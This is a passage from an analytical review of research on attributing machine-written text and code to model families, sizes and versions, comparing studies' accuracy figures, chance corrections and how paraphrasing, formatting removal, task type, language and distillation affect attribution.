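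Antoun and colleagues write that the majority of confusions were between models of the same family. This probably refers to the most frequent individual confusions, with many smaller ones spread across other families, rather than to most of the wrong answers. The classifier that identified exact models was right about 18% of the time. If more than half of its wrong answers had been in the right family, converting each answer to its family would have given the right family about 59% of the time. The classifier trained specifically on families scored 37%. It had fewer texts overall, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

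In the family test, the clearest confusion was between GPT-2 and Cerebras-GPT. The classifier labelled about 36% of GPT-2's texts correctly and attributed 34% to Cerebras-GPT. Both families use the GPT-2 architecture. Their training data differ, but Cerebras-GPT was trained on the Pile, which includes an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Families from different developers can therefore produce similar text because they share an architecture and have similar training data.

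Overlapping data may also explain why the family scores were generally low. According to Antoun and colleagues, most of the models relied heavily on the Pile or parts of it, plus pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The main difference was often how each developer had cleaned the text. They also treated LLaMA and LLaMA-2 as separate families, which made the task even harder because any confusion between the two counted as a mistake.

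In the family test, the classifier recognised 79% of the human texts, 70% of the OPT texts and 52% of the BLOOM texts. Human writing isn't a model family, so including it raised a score meant to measure attribution. If the F1 for human text was around 75%, the average for the eleven model families was about 34%. Antoun and colleagues also suspected that the OPT result was partly due to OPT-125M, a very small model whose text was poor enough to stand out. Recognising that poor text would not help much in identifying text from OPT-66B.

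### A puzzle in the size results

Antoun and colleagues conclude that the largest models were the easiest to place in the right size class. In their published matrix, the classifier correctly identified the size class of 60% of the texts from models above 50 billion parameters, 13% of those from models of 5 to 10 billion and 19% of those from models below 1 billion. It assigned nearly half of the texts from each of the smaller classes to the 10 to 20 billion class.

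The size labels on that matrix are very probably in reverse order. With the labels as printed, the matrix and the number of texts in each class imply a macro-F1 of about 34%. Reversing the order on both axes gives 38%, the score the paper reports. The classifier's most frequent prediction then becomes 5 to 10 billion parameters, the most common class in its training data, as we would expect from an uncertain classifier.

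On this reading, the conclusion reverses. The classifier recognised 60% of the texts from models below 1 billion parameters but only 19% of those from models above 50 billion, and it labelled 45% of the texts from these largest models as coming from models with 5 to 10 billion. This fits better with how easy OPT-125M was to spot. It also suggests that the classifier was mostly detecting the clumsiness of very small models, which does little to help distinguish competent models by size.

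The unequal classes also make the score harder to interpret. With the labels reversed, the classifier chose correctly among six size classes about 42% of the time, against 24% for always giving the most common answer. It had clearly learned something about size, but it was still wrong more often than right. In about two-thirds of its errors, it chose a neighbouring class. Some of these errors are caused by the class boundaries, because models of 7 billion and 12 billion parameters count as different sizes even if they write almost identically.

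A related experiment found that compressing a model leaves almost no trace in its text. Antoun and colleagues stored the weights of LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models at 4 bits per number instead of 16, which shrinks the files to roughly a quarter, and trained a classifier to tell the compressed models' texts from the originals'. It was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier could detect other small changes in word choice, since it separated watermarked from ordinary text 82.3% of the time without knowing the watermark's rule. Size on disk therefore seems to have very little effect on how a model writes, and running a compressed copy of LLaMA will probably not disguise its family.

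### A later contest with families as the labels

By 2026 at least one large contest used model families as its labels, although for computer code instead of prose. *SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Nakov, 2025) announced a contest on machine-generated code as part of SemEval, an annual series of language technology contests. One part asked teams to "determine which LLM generated the code", but the eleven labels were human and ten model families, so teams did not have to name the exact model.

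*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) lists the ten: OpenAI, Meta's Llama, IBM's Granite, Qwen, Phi, DeepSeek, Mistral, 01.AI, BigCode and Gemma. The list mixes developers, such as OpenAI and 01.AI, with model families, such as Phi and Gemma, which Microsoft and Google release alongside other models.

The training data were extremely unbalanced. People had written 442,000 of the 500,000 code samples, while 10,000 came from OpenAI's models and 2,000 each from Gemma and BigCode. When Chauhan and Nur trained a classifier without correcting for this imbalance, its accuracy was 88.4% and its macro-F1 was 8.6%. Answering "human" every time would have given almost exactly the same scores. Giving the rare labels more weight in training raised macro-F1 on the validation data to 34.5% but lowered accuracy to 78.7%.

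The official test was harder because it included models that were not in the training data, although other models from their families were. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a macro-F1 of 39.6%, which placed them 13th of 34. The seventh-placed team scored 42.2% and the organisers' baseline 22.9%, while random guessing would score about 9%. A system at this level would still be unreliable for judging a single piece of code.

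On a related set of code samples, Skurla and colleagues' system was good at recognising human, OpenAI and BigCode code but often confused the other families. Chauhan and Nur suggest that models write similar code because they learned from many of the same public repositories and have similar architectures, and because a programming exercise has a limited number of sensible solutions. The last reason would apply less to an essay. Comments and other natural-language text in the code may also provide clues. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), who came fifth, found that a general-purpose language model did better than models pretrained for code, and their analysis draws attention to this text.

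*AICD Bench* (2026), another benchmark for generated code, includes a family task and calls family attribution "more scalable" than identifying individual models. It defines a family as related models that share an architecture and training approach but may differ in size, capability or specialisation. Identifying the exact model can also work for code. *The Hidden DNA of LLM Generated JavaScript Structural Patterns Enable High Accuracy* (2026) found that individual models leave distinct signatures in their JavaScript, even when they share a family or size.

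## Chat models answering ordinary and near-empty prompts, 2025 to 2026

The early experiments used mostly base models, but most machine-written text that people see today comes from chat models answering requests. Chat models from different developers are much easier to tell apart than base models. Two experiments on newer models compared the differences between families with the differences between models within a family. One studied answers to ordinary requests, and the other studied what models write when the prompt has no subject.

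### Five chat models answering the same requests

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered the same 11,000 prompts from UltraChat, a varied collection of dialogues and instructions. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. The classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents it), with an added layer that picks one of the five models. It read at most the first 512 tokens of each answer.

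The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude was the easiest to recognise, at 99.5%, and DeepSeek the hardest, at 95.2%. The most common mistake was attributing DeepSeek's answers to GPT-4o, which happened with 3.8% of them.

Much weaker classifiers also did well. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 91.1%, and a logistic regression based only on the words and word pairs in each answer reached 85.5%. When Sun and colleagues added five smaller open models to the five chat models, accuracy fell only to 92.2%.

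However, the five-way test included only one model from each developer, so a classifier that had learned features specific to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score as well as one that had learned features common to all Claude models. The 97.1% accuracy could therefore come from recognizing exact models, families, or both, and the classifier is less accurate on later versions.

A classifier trained to identify which chat model wrote an answer also works on new kinds of prompts. Sun and colleagues used four open chat models of similar size: Llama 3.1 (8B), Gemma 2 (9B), Qwen2.5 (7B) and Mistral v3 (7B). A classifier trained on their UltraChat answers scored 96.3% on other UltraChat answers, 92.4% on answers to WildChat prompts and 89.9% on answers to LmsysChat prompts. The last two scores are probably better guides to everyday text, because WildChat and LmsysChat contain requests from real users.

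The user's sampling settings seem to matter little. When the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of five temperatures had produced a Llama answer, it was right only 37.9% of the time, against 20% by chance. Telling apart two sampling methods, such as always taking the most likely token and drawing at random, never exceeded 60% accuracy, against 50% by chance. These small differences are unlikely to hide the much larger ones between model families.

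### Four families against four sizes

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. This test can be fairly compared with the one on the four open families, because both have four labels and one model per label.

| What the classifier had to separate | Labels | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
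| Chat models from five developers | 5 | 20% | 97.1% | 96% |
| Open chat models from four families | 4 | 25% | 96.3% | 95% |
| Base versions of those four models | 4 | 25% | 87.3% | 83% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model | 4 | 25% | 59.8% | 46% |

The classifier's corrected score was about twice as high for families as for sizes. It got 46% on sizes, compared with the 33% that Suzuki and colleagues obtained with three models trained on identical data. Differences between the models other than size may explain some of the gap, although the two experiments also used different classifiers and kinds of text.

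The results for pairs of Qwen models suggest that the classifier picked up more than size. It separated the 14B model from the 32B only 63.1% of the time, but the 32B from the 72B 84.8% of the time, even though the larger model in each pair is about 2.3 times the size of the smaller. It distinguished the 72B model from each of its three siblings with 83% to 86% accuracy. If only size mattered, the 7B model should have been the easiest to distinguish from the 72B, but the 14B was slightly easier. Perhaps Qwen trained the largest model somewhat differently. Modarres and colleagues also found that some pairs of sibling models remained highly separable, while others could be told apart only modestly better than chance.

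Models from the same family at different stages of training can be as distinct as models from different families. The classifier distinguished the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B 96.8% of the time. The prompts may explain part of this, because in the main tests the base models continued web pages while the chat models answered requests. But chat models also have habits that base models mostly lack, such as greeting the user and making lists.

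Post-training also seems to make families more distinct. The base versions of Llama and Qwen were the hardest pair to separate, at 81.7%, while their chat versions reached 97.8%. Again, the prompts and sampling differed, so post-training may not explain the whole increase.

### What survives shuffling and rewriting

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase, translate and summarise the texts.

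| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four open chat models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Same, with words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Same, with letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
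| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Word choice accounts for much of what distinguishes the models' text. Shuffling the words removes grammar, argument and layout, but the classifier still identified the source of nearly nine in ten texts. The most distinctive phrases were ordinary. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the other models.

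Formatting also helps identify chat models. With every word replaced by a placeholder, the pattern of headers, bold text, lists and code blocks was enough to attribute text with 73.1% accuracy. Claude used few headers and little bold text, while GPT-4o often put the key point of each list item in bold. Base models mostly write plain text, so their formatting revealed little.

These cues overlap, so removing one lowers accuracy only slightly. When Sun and colleagues asked the four open chat models to avoid all formatting, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. Asking instead for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%.

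Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact word choice, which is plausible but not established by the experiment. A paraphrase or a Chinese translation changes the words but may keep the order of the points, the level of detail, the length and the lists. The classifier could be responding to an answer's organisation as well as its meaning. Summaries remove most of that organisation, and they caused by far the largest drop in accuracy of the three.

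The score for summaries also varies. An appendix to the published version gives 63.7% for the same five chat models with GPT-4o mini as the summariser and 71.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. Even the lowest figure, 58.1%, is 48% after correction for chance, so some differences in content remain in the summaries.

The researchers retrained the classifier for each alteration, so the table shows how much identifying information remains in the altered text, not how well a classifier trained on ordinary answers would handle a paraphrase. An investigator who didn't know that someone had paraphrased a text, or which tool they had used, would probably do worse.

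### Similar content in different words

The five chat models in that test are now about two years old. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models, most of them more recent, on 25 features of their writing. For each feature they measured the average distance between two answers to the same prompt by one model (D_intra), between two answers to it by different models (D_inter), and between random answers from the whole collection (D_random). They then calculated

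N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

An N of 1 means answers from different models are as alike as two answers from the same model. An N of 0 means they are no more alike than random answers, so features with a low N distinguish models well.

Qiu and colleagues write that models "say similar things in different words". Overall meaning, measured by comparing embeddings, had the highest N, at 0.91. Overlap in wording scored 0.34, the use of headers 0.24, stock openings 0.12 and stock closings 0.10. Two answers from the same model differed in whether they used headers 8% of the time, compared with 40% for answers from different models.

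This makes it less likely that meaning was the main source of Sun and colleagues' high scores. The two findings are still compatible, because a classifier with thousands of examples can use small but consistent differences in content, even if they are much smaller than the gap between two unrelated answers.

Many of the distinctive habits have become stronger. Qiu and colleagues compared one release per year from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite) from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models grew by 169% for closings, 85% for openings and 78% for variety of vocabulary. The models became more alike in their use of lists, and the distance in overall meaning shrank by 10%. Most of the models were small, so larger commercial ones may behave differently. The study did not attempt attribution, and its average over all 18 models combines models from the same family with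 unrelated ones.

They found that many of these conventions first become pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, when a model is trained on example conversations. Later training stages strengthened some differences and weakened others. Models from the same family that were trained on the same conversations would therefore tend to share openings and closings.

### Prompts without a subject

All of these tests gave the models a topic. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) tried to avoid this by using 36 prompts that name no topic, six in each of six styles. Some were conversational, such as "Actually,", some resembled the start of a research summary, such as "This paper discusses", and some were just a punctuation mark.

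Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the markers that software normally puts around a user's message to signal that the model should reply. Models tend to answer a near-empty prompt by asking what the user wants if the template is present, but continue the text if it is missing. Kwon and Zou generated 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each of 16 open models, cut off any text that got stuck repeating itself, and used GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, to label the topics.

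| Family | Models | What its texts drifted towards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%), often at an advanced level |
| DeepSeek | 2 | Religion (4.6%), more than in any other family |
| Llama | 5 | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%) |
| Qwen | 7 | Multiple-choice exam questions |

The families also differed within topics. On programming, DeepSeek models often wrote about Fortran, Llama and Qwen models about Python, and GPT-OSS models about algorithm design.

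Using GPT-OSS-120B to label texts from its own family could have biased these results. Kwon and Zou therefore had Gemini and Claude models relabel about an eighth of the texts. Each model's labels matched the original labels on 72% to 75% of those texts, and the main differences between families remained.

The topics each family writes about probably reflect its training data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that text written without context resembled the pretraining data more closely than text that continued a long passage, because the passage narrows the range of topics. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen writes exam questions because it was trained extensively on exam material.

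### Naming the family and the model from free text

Kwon and Zou then trained a logistic regression to identify which of the 16 models had written a text, using only the text's embedding. They trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. It got the exact model right for 49.6% of those texts and the family right for 80.4%.

The correction for chance needs care because the families differ in size. Guessing uniformly among the four labels would be right 25% of the time, but always answering "Qwen" would be right about 44% of the time, because seven of the 16 models are Qwens.

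| Question | Labels | Baseline | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 16 | 6.3% (even guessing) | 49.6% | 46% |
| Family | 4 | 25% (even guessing) | 80.4% | 74% |
| Family | 4 | 44% (always "Qwen") | 80.4% | 65% |

Family attribution clearly beat even the stricter baseline. When the classifier named the wrong model, it still chose one from the right family about 61% of the time, compared with about 28% if its errors had been spread evenly over the other 15 models. Grouping by family helped because the classifier tended to confuse models from the same family.

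Most of these confusions were between closely related models that differ only in size. The topics of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B had a similarity of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the second is six times as large. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 have the same number of parameters, yet their topics were less alike than those of most pairs from the same family. In this experiment, a change of version could affect a model's topics more than a large change in size.

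The classifier may have used more than topic, since an embedding can also reflect language and grammar. But Qiu and colleagues tested embeddings from the same family of embedding models and found that they were only weakly linked to formatting and length. The classifier therefore probably relied mostly on subject matter and other content.

### Style and choice of subject

The two experiments measure different kinds of evidence. Suppose *t* is the subject of a text *y*, and A and B are two possible sources. For a given prompt, the evidence for A over B is

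log [p_A(y) / p_B(y)] = log [p_A(t) / p_B(t)] + log [p_A(y | t) / p_B(y | t)]

The p(t) term compares how likely each model was to choose the subject, and the p(y | t) term compares how likely each was to write this text about it.

With Kwon and Zou's prompts, the choice of subject can be strong evidence of the model family. A religious text was about 2.4 times as likely from a DeepSeek model as from a Llama model, and more than 90 times as likely as from a GPT-OSS model. If the four families were equally common, a religious text would have about a 50% chance of coming from DeepSeek. But if a user asks for a sermon, every model writes about religion, so the likelihood ratio for the subject is one and only the style of the sermon is left as evidence. This was always the case for Sun and colleagues' classifier, because all the models answered the same prompts.

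Even a few words in a prompt can influence what a model writes about. Kwon and Zou's prompts that resembled research summaries led to more text about medicine and biology, while their conversational prompts led to more about mathematics and programming.

Chat models seem to write about a narrow range of topics even when the user lets them choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) told 20 chat models from ten providers to write about anything they wanted. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) similarly found that a post-trained model settled on fewer topics than its base model when the prompt left the topic open. A narrow range would make attribution easier if each family had its own favourite topics, but the essays in Wang and colleagues' study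 suggest that families share many of them.

Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, with and without the chat template. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the metaphors also included mirrors, architects and currency.

### What helps with a found text

An investigator with a found text can use its style but should usually ignore its subject, because whoever requested the text probably chose the subject. If programmers prefer Claude, a programming tutorial is somewhat more likely to come from Claude, but that is evidence about the users, so it belongs in the investigator's starting probabilities.

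The boundary between subject and style is blurred. A user who asks for advice on saving money chooses the subject but usually leaves the choice of tips, their order and their level of detail to the model. These choices may help explain why Sun and colleagues' paraphrases remained recognisable.

Topic preferences are more useful to someone who can run the suspected model. That person can give it hundreds of near-empty prompts and compare its mix of topics with that of known families. The comparison also requires control over the chat template, which is easy with downloaded weights but often impossible through a commercial chat service.

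Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a web page may delete the greeting and the closing offer of help, and the page may discard the formatting. Word choice is harder to remove without rewriting the text. Sun and colleagues' classifier improved when it was given more of an answer, with little further gain after about 256 tokens. It could identify the source about half the time from the first token alone, but people are likely to cut the opening of a chatbot's answer.

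## Eight families and their close relatives compared, October 2026

Scores for telling families apart and scores for telling siblings apart are hard to compare because they usually come from experiments with different prompts, classifiers and amounts of training text. In October 2026, Modarres and colleagues removed most of these differences. They gave the same prompts to unrelated models, siblings, teachers and their students, and lightly modified copies of a single model, then tried to tell them apart with the same method.

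### Nineteen models and four kinds of evidence

The main set has 19 chat models from eight families: four from Llama, three from Qwen, and two each from Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so the eight families come from seven developers. To compare families, the researchers took one model from each: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 (31B), DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

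Every model answered the same 799 prompts. About half came from Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests, and a quarter from No Robots, a general set of instructions. The researchers designed the other 200, and an OpenAI model drafted the wording. These 200 cover five tasks, with 40 prompts each: explaining, advising, creative writing, rewriting a supplied passage and combining four supplied notes. About 95% of the answers were longer than 50 words.

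Modarres and colleagues described each answer with four groups of features:

- Layout: 25 measures of length, paragraphs, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition.
- Grammar and style: 17 measures, such as variety of vocabulary and the share of function words, plus the frequency of short sequences of parts of speech.
- Words and characters: the weighted frequencies of up to 10,000 words, word pairs and strings of three to five characters.
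- Embedding: 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI embedding model, which mainly reflect content but also pick up some style.

The classifier was a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w* that it has learned for each family, adds up the results and converts the totals into probabilities:

P(family k | text) = exp(w_k · x) / Σ exp(w_j · x)

The sum runs over all eight families. The researchers trained the classifier on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested it on every answer. That left about 640 training answers per family, compared with the 10,000 per model that Sun and colleagues used.

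### What editing removes

Using all four groups of features, the classifier identified the correct family for 81.4% of the unedited answers, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Modarres and colleagues then stripped the answers in stages, first cutting up to 15 words from each end, then removing the formatting, and finally removing capital letters, punctuation and symbols. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either a third of the sentences or the whole answer.

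| Version of the answer | Layout | Grammar and style | Words and characters | Embedding | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Ends cut | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Ends cut, no formatting | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Same, without capitals or punctuation | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| A third of sentences paraphrased | 50.9% | 58.2% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
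| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Word and character features accounted for nearly all the classifier's accuracy on unedited text, where the other three groups together added just over one point. Layout features were the most fragile, which makes sense because stripping deletes most of what they measure. Even after a full paraphrase and all the stripping, the classifier was right 55.9% of the time, or about 50% after correction for chance.

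These scores are lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1% for five chat models, probably because this test had more labels and far less training text. The classifier's simplicity seems to matter less, since a small neural network reached only 82.0% on the same features. This test, like theirs, had only one model per family, so its scores may partly reflect recognition of exact models rather than families.

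The researchers also seem to have retrained the classifier for each kind of editing, as Sun and colleagues did, so a kind of paraphrasing it wasn't trained on would probably lower accuracy more.

### How much text is enough

To study length, Modarres and colleagues took passages from the beginning, middle or end of answers of at least 400 words. On paraphrased and stripped text, accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle, about 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 50% with the full answer. Accuracy was higher on unedited text but followed the same pattern.

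After correction for chance, the 22% falls to about 11%, so a heavily edited snippet is nearly useless for attribution. The advantage of endings fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that stock closings are among the features that differ most between models. Stripping removes the last 15 words, but a closing summary or offer of further help can easily be longer.

Surprisingly, these long answers were harder to attribute than the full set, where the score was 55.9%. This may be because length is a clue, and it helps less when all the answers are long.

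### Advice is easy to attribute and rewriting is hard

The type of request affects attribution accuracy about as much as editing does. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on the Infinity-Chat and No Robots prompts and tested it on the five tasks they designed, with 40 answers per model for each task. The table shows the share of answers that the classifier attributed correctly, and the last column averages the six families other than Claude and Llama.

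| Task | All eight families | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 94.2% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% | 95.0% | 100% | 84.6% |
| Explanation | 84.7% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 80.4% |
| Combining four notes | 39.4% | 100% | 90.0% | 20.8% |
| Rewriting a passage | 35.9% | 75.0% | 55.0% | 26.3% |

Any two models will produce similar text when rewriting the same passage, because they have to keep the content and often much of the wording. When giving advice, a model chooses the points, their order and the wording.

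Attribution on the two constrained tasks was not much better than guessing for six of the families. The high figures for Claude and Llama are for recall only, so they may partly reflect a tendency to choose those two families in uncertain cases.

This is a serious practical limit because people often ask chatbots to polish a draft or summarise their notes. The headline score of 81.4% therefore also depends on the mix of prompts, and would probably have been much lower if rewriting and note-combining had made up half of them instead of a tenth.

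Knowing the prompt helps. The researchers took the embedding of each answer and subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt:

e′ = e − (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈) / 8

This removes what the answers share because of the task. It raised the embedding's accuracy from 30% to 49% on rewriting and from 26% to 53% on combining notes. An investigator who has the prompt could do something similar by running the prompt through every candidate model.

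Attribution is less accurate on new prompts, even when the task is open-ended. When Modarres and colleagues trained on three of their four prompt sets and tested on the fourth, average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.5%. Two of the sets are separate samples from Infinity-Chat, so the drop would probably be larger with four different sources.

### A classifier trained in one language often fails in another

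Attribution works about as well in Persian and Chinese as in English if the classifier is trained on text in the same language. Modarres and colleagues translated the prompts, collected new answers, and obtained 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese.

A classifier trained in one of the three languages and tested in another was right only 33.4% of the time on average. The best result was 39.0%, when trained on English and tested on Chinese, and the worst was 19.7%, when trained on Persian and tested on English. Accuracy was lower than within a single language partly because the researchers had to leave out words and characters, their strongest features. But accuracy with the embedding alone, which they used in both settings, also fell, from between 66% and 70% within a language to 30.6% across languages.

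Two larger experiments support this. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers could tell apart seven older models and human writers in 18 languages. The best macro-F1 was 93% with training on all the languages, 68% with Russian alone and 43% with English alone. A shortage of training text doesn't explain most of the gap, since a classifier trained only on Spanish scored 90% on Spanish but 56% on the full set of languages.

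*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used whole books from five recent models, averaging about 59,000 words. One classifier trained on Italian books scored 98.1% on Spanish ones, so some habits survive a change of language. Chinese was the hardest target, averaging 58.2% even with plenty of training data. Methods that count words and word sequences fell to nearly zero across languages. They scored worse than guessing because the system could decline to answer when it was unsure, and Greco and colleagues counted each refusal as a miss.

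An investigator who needs to attribute Persian text should therefore collect Persian examples from each family. English examples are a poor substitute.

### Siblings two at a time

Modarres and colleagues next trained a separate classifier for each pair of models from the same family. Guessing would be right half the time. The scores below are for unedited answers, with classifiers using all four groups of features.

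| Pair | Main difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Size | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | Size | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Size and version | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Version | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash and its 0731 update | Version | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Generation | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Product tier | 70.5% |
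| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Generation | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Generation | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B | Size and post-training | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B | Size and post-training | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B | Architecture | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Product tier | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Version and product line | 82.9% |
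| Mistral Small 24B (January 2025) and Small 3.2 | Version | 94.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were the hardest pair to tell apart. They come from the same release and differ mainly in size; the larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters. The classifier was right only about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%, and its accuracy fell to 54.7% after a full paraphrase and stripping. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used the largest model in the release, with 405 billion parameters, to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which may have made their writing similar.

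Gaps of two or three points in the table mean little, because each test has about 1,600 answers and chance alone can move a score by that much. An appendix to the same paper gives slightly different scores for the Llama pairs, including 62.1% for the hardest one. That pair comes last in both versions, but the order of the middle pairs changes.

Modarres and colleagues conclude that differences between generations are often easier to detect than differences in size within a generation. This is true for Llama, though by modest margins, but it is less clear for other families. For example, the classifier separated Qwen3 14B from 32B more easily than it separated DeepSeek's model from its update.

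As with Sun and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models, the smallest Qwen3 model was no easier to tell from the largest than the 14B was, so size is unlikely to be the main influence. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen put its flagship models, including the 32B, through four stages of post-training but trained the lighter ones, including the 8B and 14B, by distillation from larger Qwen3 models. This difference fits the results better than parameter counts do, because the 8B and 14B were trained the same way and the 32B was not.

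The two Mistral models have the same number of parameters and the same developer, but the classifier told them apart 94.4% of the time. Mistral must have changed something important other than size between the versions.

### Comparing 81% with 61%

The scores were 81.4% for families and 61.4% for the hardest Llama pair. This 20-point gap badly understates how much easier families are to identify, because the family test had eight possible answers and the Llama test had two. After the usual correction for chance, the scores are 79% and 23%.

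Another way to compare them is to estimate what the family classifier would score with only two candidates. Suppose that it is right with probability *a* among K families and spreads its errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones. If we keep only the answers that name the true family or one particular rival, the accuracy is

pair accuracy ≈ a / (a + (1 − a) / (K − 1))

With *a* at 81.4% and eight families, each wrong family gets about 2.7% of the answers, so the pair accuracy is 81.4 / (81.4 + 2.7), or about 97%. This is a rough conversion, and Modarres and colleagues did not measure it.

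Errors are rarely spread so evenly. If half of a family's misattributed texts went to a single rival, the figure for those two would fall to about 90%, and the figures for the other six rivals would rise above 97%. However, a classifier trained just for one pair might do better than the formula predicts, because it could rely on the features that separate those two families.

Either way, unrelated models are much easier to separate than most siblings. The median score among the 15 sibling pairs is 71%, and only the Mistral pair comes close to 97%. By the reverse conversion, eight models all as alike as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B would give an eight-way accuracy of about 19%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

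The 55.9% for paraphrased and stripped text converts to about 90% on a pair. By this estimate, two families are easier to tell apart after heavy editing than most siblings are with no editing.

### Students that write unlike their teachers

Modarres and colleagues tested three pairs in which one model was distilled from the other, and none was among the hardest pairs to tell apart. This suggests that shared ancestry does not always produce similar writing.

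| Teacher | Student | Unedited | Stripped | Fully paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 71.3% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 98.6% | 88.2% |

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA made both Minitron models. NVIDIA had no access to the original training text, so it first trained the base version of each teacher a little further on its own data. It then cut out the parts of the network that seemed least important and trained the resulting smaller model to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, over 94 billion tokens for the Llama student and 380 billion for the Mistral one. Finally, it turned the students into chat models with its own post-training.

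The students therefore inherited weights and predictions from a base model, but not the post-training that gave the teacher's chat version its style. This could explain why the Llama student was easier to tell from its teacher than any Llama sibling in the study was. The 4B student was derived directly from the 8B model's weights, but the 70B model, which Meta trained separately, writes more like the 8B.

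It does not explain the 99.6% for Mistral, because Sreenivas and colleagues used the same post-training recipe for both students. One clue is that the layout features still separated the Mistral pair 98.4% of the time on stripped text, where they capture little besides length and repetition. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers, that figure fell to 73.1%. We would expect both results if one of the models often rambled or repeated itself and the paraphraser tidied up its answers.

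A base model given chat prompts might behave like that, and Modarres and colleagues may have used the student's base version, since they do not give its exact identifier. Sun and colleagues easily separated a base model from its chat version, so using the base version could explain most of the gap. The Mistral result is therefore weak evidence that distillation itself produces a new style.

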